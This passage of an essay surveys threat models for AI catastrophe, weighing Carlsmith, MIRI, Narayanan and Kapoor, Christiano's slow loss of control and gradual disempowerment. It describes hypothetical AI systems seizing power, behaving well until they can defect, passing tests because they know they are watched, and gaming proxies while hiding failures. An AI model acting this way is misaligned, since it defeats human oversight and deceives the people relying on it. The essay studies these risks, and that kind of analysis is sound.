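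Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this in their book. They suppose that an AI will have a huge mix of preferences, and that at least one will probably be open-ended, so that a little more matter or energy always helps. If an AI had 50 preferences and each had a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 92 per cent. Carlsmith replies that an AI with such a preference may still not act on it, because it may dislike the means, fear the consequences of failing, or be fairly content with what it has. Plenty of people would like to run a country but never attempt a coup. One open-ended preference is enough to lead an AI to take over only if doing so has almost no downside for the AI, which may be true of a vast superintelligence but is much less likely for the systems that come before it.

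Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulties. Customers will want AI that makes money over ten years, and a rule against breaking the law gets in the way of that. A system that is good at getting round obstacles may also get round the rule by finding the nearest method the rule doesn't cover. If there are 1,000 routes to power and the AI's ethical constraints exclude 99 per cent of them, ten remain. Making the constraints absolute creates another problem, because an AI that treated any risk of lying as unacceptable might say almost nothing.

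By the classic argument, even an AI with perfect values would take over, because power would help it do good. So if people want to remain in charge, giving an AI the right objective isn't enough, and they need to guard against its willingness to seize power at all. This threat model differs somewhat from the specification failure in the classic stories.

Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat each case of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many cases of good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on machines that are smarter than people and have motives nobody understands. He wants early systems to help find a better alignment method before anyone builds a full superintelligence. When he published the essay he was about to join Anthropic, though he said he was speaking only for himself. His argument is a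 reason to think moderately powerful systems are less likely to cause a catastrophe, but he largely leaves it to those systems to work out how to make much stronger ones safe.

### Whether anyone would give it the factory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the idea that superintelligence will arrive suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In response to the paperclip maximiser scenario, they argue that a machine would have to prove reliable in less important tasks before anyone gave it control of something important. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

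This is a good answer to the worry about a machine that takes every word literally, since such a machine would fail early and often. It works less well when tests don't reveal the fault, as with GPT-4o's flattering update. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and that this is how people normally make technology safe. They also regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on with testing and monitoring. MIRI would reply that a machine that knows it is being tested can pass every test, and that the first serious failure may leave nobody to fix it.

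The argument from slow adoption also doesn't cover the companies that build AI. Hospitals and power companies may take decades to trust AI, but an AI company can use its newest model in its own research straight away. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be wrong about the few laboratories where a superintelligence would come from, even if they are right about almost all of the economy.

The two sides recommend very different policies. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whoever or whatever causes it. They fear that strict controls would concentrate AI in a few hands and make the world more fragile. If they are right, treating the classic scenarios as the main threat would waste effort and could increase other risks.

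### Whose fears are these?

The technology writer Erik Larson makes a more basic complaint in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), which is that thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal less about AI than about human intuitions and fears. He begins with older examples. In 1714 Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk around inside, and said that a visitor would find only parts pushing other parts, with nothing to explain a perception. At sixteen, Albert Einstein wondered what the world would look like to someone running alongside a beam of light.

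Leibniz's machine leaves people with a strong intuition and no obvious way to check it, whereas Einstein's question eventually led to a theory that physicists could test. The paperclip story resembles both. Part of it is the prediction that a system searching for a high score will exploit any gap between the score and its purpose, and researchers have now seen this happen many times. Nobody has tested the step from there to a ruined planet, which rests largely on intuition. Larson's criticism therefore applies most strongly to that step, which is the part that would justify making the story the main threat model.

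Others suspect the motives of people who tell these stories. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that these arguments are "sci-fi" and help the leading laboratories recruit (ABC News, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026). Companies may well profit from seeming to hold world-changing power. But Yudkowsky was writing about lethal paperclip machines in 2003, when there was no such industry to promote, and MIRI wants to stop these companies from building what they are trying to build.

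### Losing control slowly

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes things going wrong gradually rather than through a sudden takeover, which he thought unlikely. In the essay's account, AI becomes very good at achieving what people can measure, while what they can't measure falls behind. It gets better at persuading people than at helping them find out what is true, and better at raising their reported satisfaction than at helping them live well.

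If a police force has to reduce reported crime, and victims report 600 of the 1,000 crimes committed each year, the force can halve the reported figure by preventing half the crimes or by discouraging half the reports. Discouraging reports may be much easier. A human police chief can do this too, but a powerful AI would be better at finding such methods and at hiding that crime had not fallen. In Christiano's account, life improves at first because the proxies still reflect real conditions. Later, companies, governments and police forces all report excellent figures, and people who sense that something is wrong have to argue with systems that are better at arguing than they are.

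Institutions have always used flawed measures, and customers, journalists and voters have often corrected them, as public ridicule did with GPT-4o. Christiano worries that these corrections depend on human judgement, which the systems learn to influence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested revising the proxy regularly, but that depends on human judgement too.

This threat model keeps the central idea of both classic scenarios without the superintelligence. It is particularly close to human wireheading, since a system could raise reported satisfaction by persuading people that they are satisfied instead of by using electrodes, though persuasion is much less reliable. Christiano also described a second danger, much closer to MIRI's account, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well until a crisis gives them a chance to stop.

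*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, goes further, describing a threat that could arise even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Firms, states and cultures have served people partly because these institutions depended on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. A government funded by taxes on automated factories could ignore its citizens as easily as one funded by oil. Each decision to replace people with AI may still make sense to whoever makes it.

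The faulty objective here belongs to the institutions. Economic output, for instance, is a proxy for how well people live. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60 per cent of it. If automation raises output to 1,000 but the workers' share falls to 5 per cent, they receive 50 instead of 60, although the proxy has risen tenfold. People might still do well if they owned the machines or if governments shared out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose the political influence to insist on this at about the same time as they lost their wages. The change would be slow enough for people to react, but they would have to act while institutions still needed them.

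### When the machine does as it is told

Deliberate misuse involves no specification failure, because the machine carries out the harmful objective that somebody meant to give it. Franzen fears people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others more than he fears AI killing everyone. In the passages that Axios quotes, Amodei names biology as by far his greatest concern about terrorism.

The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with research into mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The report also cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which thought that current safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. RAND warned that this could change if armed forces gave AI a role in the decision or if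 it gained unauthorised access to the systems. In RAND's scenario for an attack with a new disease, humans still supervise and carry out the attack.

Misuse and specification failure can call for opposite remedies. If the danger is a machine that doesn't do what people want, researchers should make it follow instructions more faithfully, but a more faithful machine is also more useful to a terrorist. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and the easier access to dangerous technologies, not whether the machine escapes control. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible, and that much well-meant alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

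That criticism applies more to some kinds of alignment work than others. Anthropic's refusal to help with the virus also concerned what its AI would do for a user. But one company's refusal protects people only as long as every other equally capable model refuses too.

An AI could also cause an accident without pursuing any steady goal and without anyone intending harm. The "hot mess" results make this more plausible, at least for long and difficult tasks. Ordinary engineering works better against such accidents than against a faulty objective. Suppose three controllers for a power station each make a wrong decision 1 per cent of the time, independently, and the station follows the majority. The station then goes wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if all three have learned the same wrong objective, they make the same wrong decisions and the vote doesn't correct them.

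AI Frontiers argues that AI would still pose a danger even if it turned out to be rather like us, because humans fight wars over scarce resources. It proposes letting sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that they have more to gain from cooperating than from fighting. A paperclip maximiser would use these rights to buy steel and would break its contracts once breaking them served its goal better, so the proposal depends on the classic scenario being wrong.

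| Threat model | What it needs | What might prevent it | Is an objective badly specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a machine with a wrong goal | Superhuman ability; a persistent goal; people unable to stop it | Control over what training instils; a halt to development | Perhaps, or training may produce a goal nobody specified |
| Slow loss of control through proxies | Widespread AI that is good at raising measured results | Better measures; independent critics with the power to change them | Yes |
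| Gradual disempowerment | AI that replaces people in most of their roles | Laws that keep institutions answerable to people | In institutions, but not necessarily in machines |
| Conflict with humanlike AI | Independent AI systems that compete for resources | Institutions that reward cooperation | No |
| Deliberate misuse | Capable AI; a malicious user | Refusals; limits on access; defences such as vaccines | No |
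| Erratic accidents | AI in charge of something dangerous | Backups; limits on its authority | No |

### Where attention lies, and where it should

The Associated Press lists paperclip factories among its doomsday scenarios, but calls them a thought experiment and treats nuclear war and engineered disease separately. It reports that many AI researchers see the danger as people, nations or groups using AI to destroy their enemies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risks, admitted that it is very hard to convey specific scenarios of how AI would end humanity. MIRI would say this is to be expected, since nobody who loses to Stockfish could have predicted the moves that beat them. That is a fair point, but a threat model without specific steps gives little idea of where to put defences.

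The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts published in February 2026, divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Loss of control is one of its eight headings, which also include cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable systems and effects on jobs. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. Its contributors disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

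A count of headings is a poor guide to priorities because the harms differ so much in size. To take invented figures, if misuse had a 5 per cent chance of causing a pandemic that killed 100 million people, the expected loss would be five million lives. A takeover that killed all eight billion people would have the same expected loss at a probability of about 0.06 per cent. Anyone who accepts even a small part of MIRI's case will put the probability above that and rank takeover first on expected deaths, while someone who thinks a step in the argument fails will put it below and rank takeover lower. No experiment has yet shown which of them is right.

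Priorities should depend on how much effort can reduce a risk as well as on the size of the risk. Misuse, flawed proxies and accidents can happen without superintelligence, and people can learn from small cases before larger ones arrive. That is a good reason to make them the everyday threat models for the next few years, whatever one thinks of the longer term. The general claim about wrong goals deserves serious work at the same time, because people have to prepare in advance for a failure that allows no second attempt, and forecasts no longer justify assuming that they have decades to do so.

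Some preparations would help against more than one threat. MIRI wants governments to be able to shut down the most advanced AI projects, which would mean tracking the hardware and agreeing who gives the order. It points out that this "off switch" would also help in lesser emergencies, such as AI systems stuck in loops that flood the internet with traffic. People who think extinction very unlikely could support it for that reason alone. The off switch would do much less against gradual disempowerment, because by the time anyone wanted to use it, hospitals, farms and governments might depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would also be a disaster.
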